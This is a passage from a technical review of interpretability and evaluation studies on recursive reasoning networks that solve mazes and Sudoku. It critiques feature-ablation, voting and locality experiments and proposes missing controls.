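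The inactive features make this more plausible. In the autoencoder, 704 of the 2,048 features were never active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time. A random set of 50 would contain only five or six that were active more than 1% of the time, unless the experimenters excluded less active ones. It would be strange for ablating such a set to do as much damage as ablating the 50 most active features, unless most of the damage came from something else.

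The missing control is to convert the state and convert it back without removing anything. Until someone reports that result, poor tools are at least as good an explanation as distributed computation. Ranking features by activation may also be a mistake, as Rodrigues and Kang themselves suggest, because a feature can be strongly active without affecting the answer. It would be fairer to rank features by their measured effect on one set of mazes and test them on another. If removing the top-ranked features still had no more effect than removing equally active random ones, the case for distributed computation would be much stronger.

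### Does the network guess?

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) argue that the model guesses, based mainly on its behaviour on Sudoku. Its error falls smoothly from round to round when averaged over many puzzles, but on single puzzles it often stays level for many rounds and then suddenly drops to zero. Sometimes the state settles on a wrong answer. The model could fail even on a Sudoku with one empty cell. Ren and Liu conclude that it jumps to the first stable answer it finds rather than approaching the solution in steps.

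They also found that more attempts helped. They added easier puzzles to the training set, relabelled the digits to create equivalent puzzles, and took a vote among ten checkpoints from the same training run, which together raised accuracy on Sudoku from 55.0% to 96.9%. They thought careful reasoning would benefit much less from repeated attempts. But voting helps any method whose mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, including a search procedure that sometimes fails.

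Little of this argument applies to mazes. Ren and Liu report in an appendix that the network nearly always found its maze solutions in the first few rounds, with hardly any of the late, sudden successes seen on Sudoku. Stable wrong answers occurred but were rarer. In most failures, the network's state kept changing when it should have settled.

Voting still helped, raising the score from 74.5% to 92.1%. This gain is hard to interpret because the score counts only exact matches with the labelled path. The network already produced valid paths in over 90% of mazes, so the vote may often have replaced another valid path with the labelled one. Adding a second version of each maze with the start and goal swapped raised the score only to 76.7%. One would also expect this from the labels' tie-breaking rule, which may choose a different shortest path when it runs from the other end. Counting valid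 and shortest paths before and after the vote would show how many more mazes the extra attempts solved.

### How far a local change spreads

If the slow state planned the whole route while the fast state handled details, one might expect a change in the slow state to spread widely. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (Miyanishi and Morimura, 2026) tested this by adding noise to a state at one square of the path and measuring where the state changed as a result. The paper's score is the share of the total change that falls on that square or the squares next to it along the path.

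In 50 mazes, the slow state scored 37.3%, compared with the 2.6% expected if the change were spread evenly. In the tiny recursive model, the slow state scored 58.0% and the fast state 3.2%. Miyanishi and Morimura conclude that the slow state tends to write information locally and that repeated updates then carry it farther. Their results are evidence against describing the slow state as simply global.

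The baseline is too weak to show much more, because it treats every square alike. Transformer layers add their output to their input, so the square that received the noise tends to keep part of it. Some of the 37.3% is probably just the original noise. Leaving that square out of the score, or running the same test on an untrained network, would show how much locality the network learned.

A second measure in the same paper, based on very small changes, finds the fast state more local than the slow one, the opposite of the first measure's result. It gives the share of the influence on a square that comes from the square itself. In the original model, that share was 33.1% for the fast state and 22.5% for the slow one.

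Even a reliable locality score would not distinguish path search from a local heuristic, because dead-end filling is a form of path search that uses only local steps. The score measures how information moves in a few updates, but testing for search requires checking whether the final route responds correctly to distant connections.

None of these maze studies used the distant-opening test described earlier and tracked the network's answer after each round. The test would be useful here because the network finds solutions so quickly. If it works out the whole route in its first two rounds, a change 60 steps beyond a fork should alter the choice at the fork by the second round. If it first marks likely corridors and corrects them later, the old choice should persist for a while. Changes of the same size that don't change the correct route would serve as the negative control.
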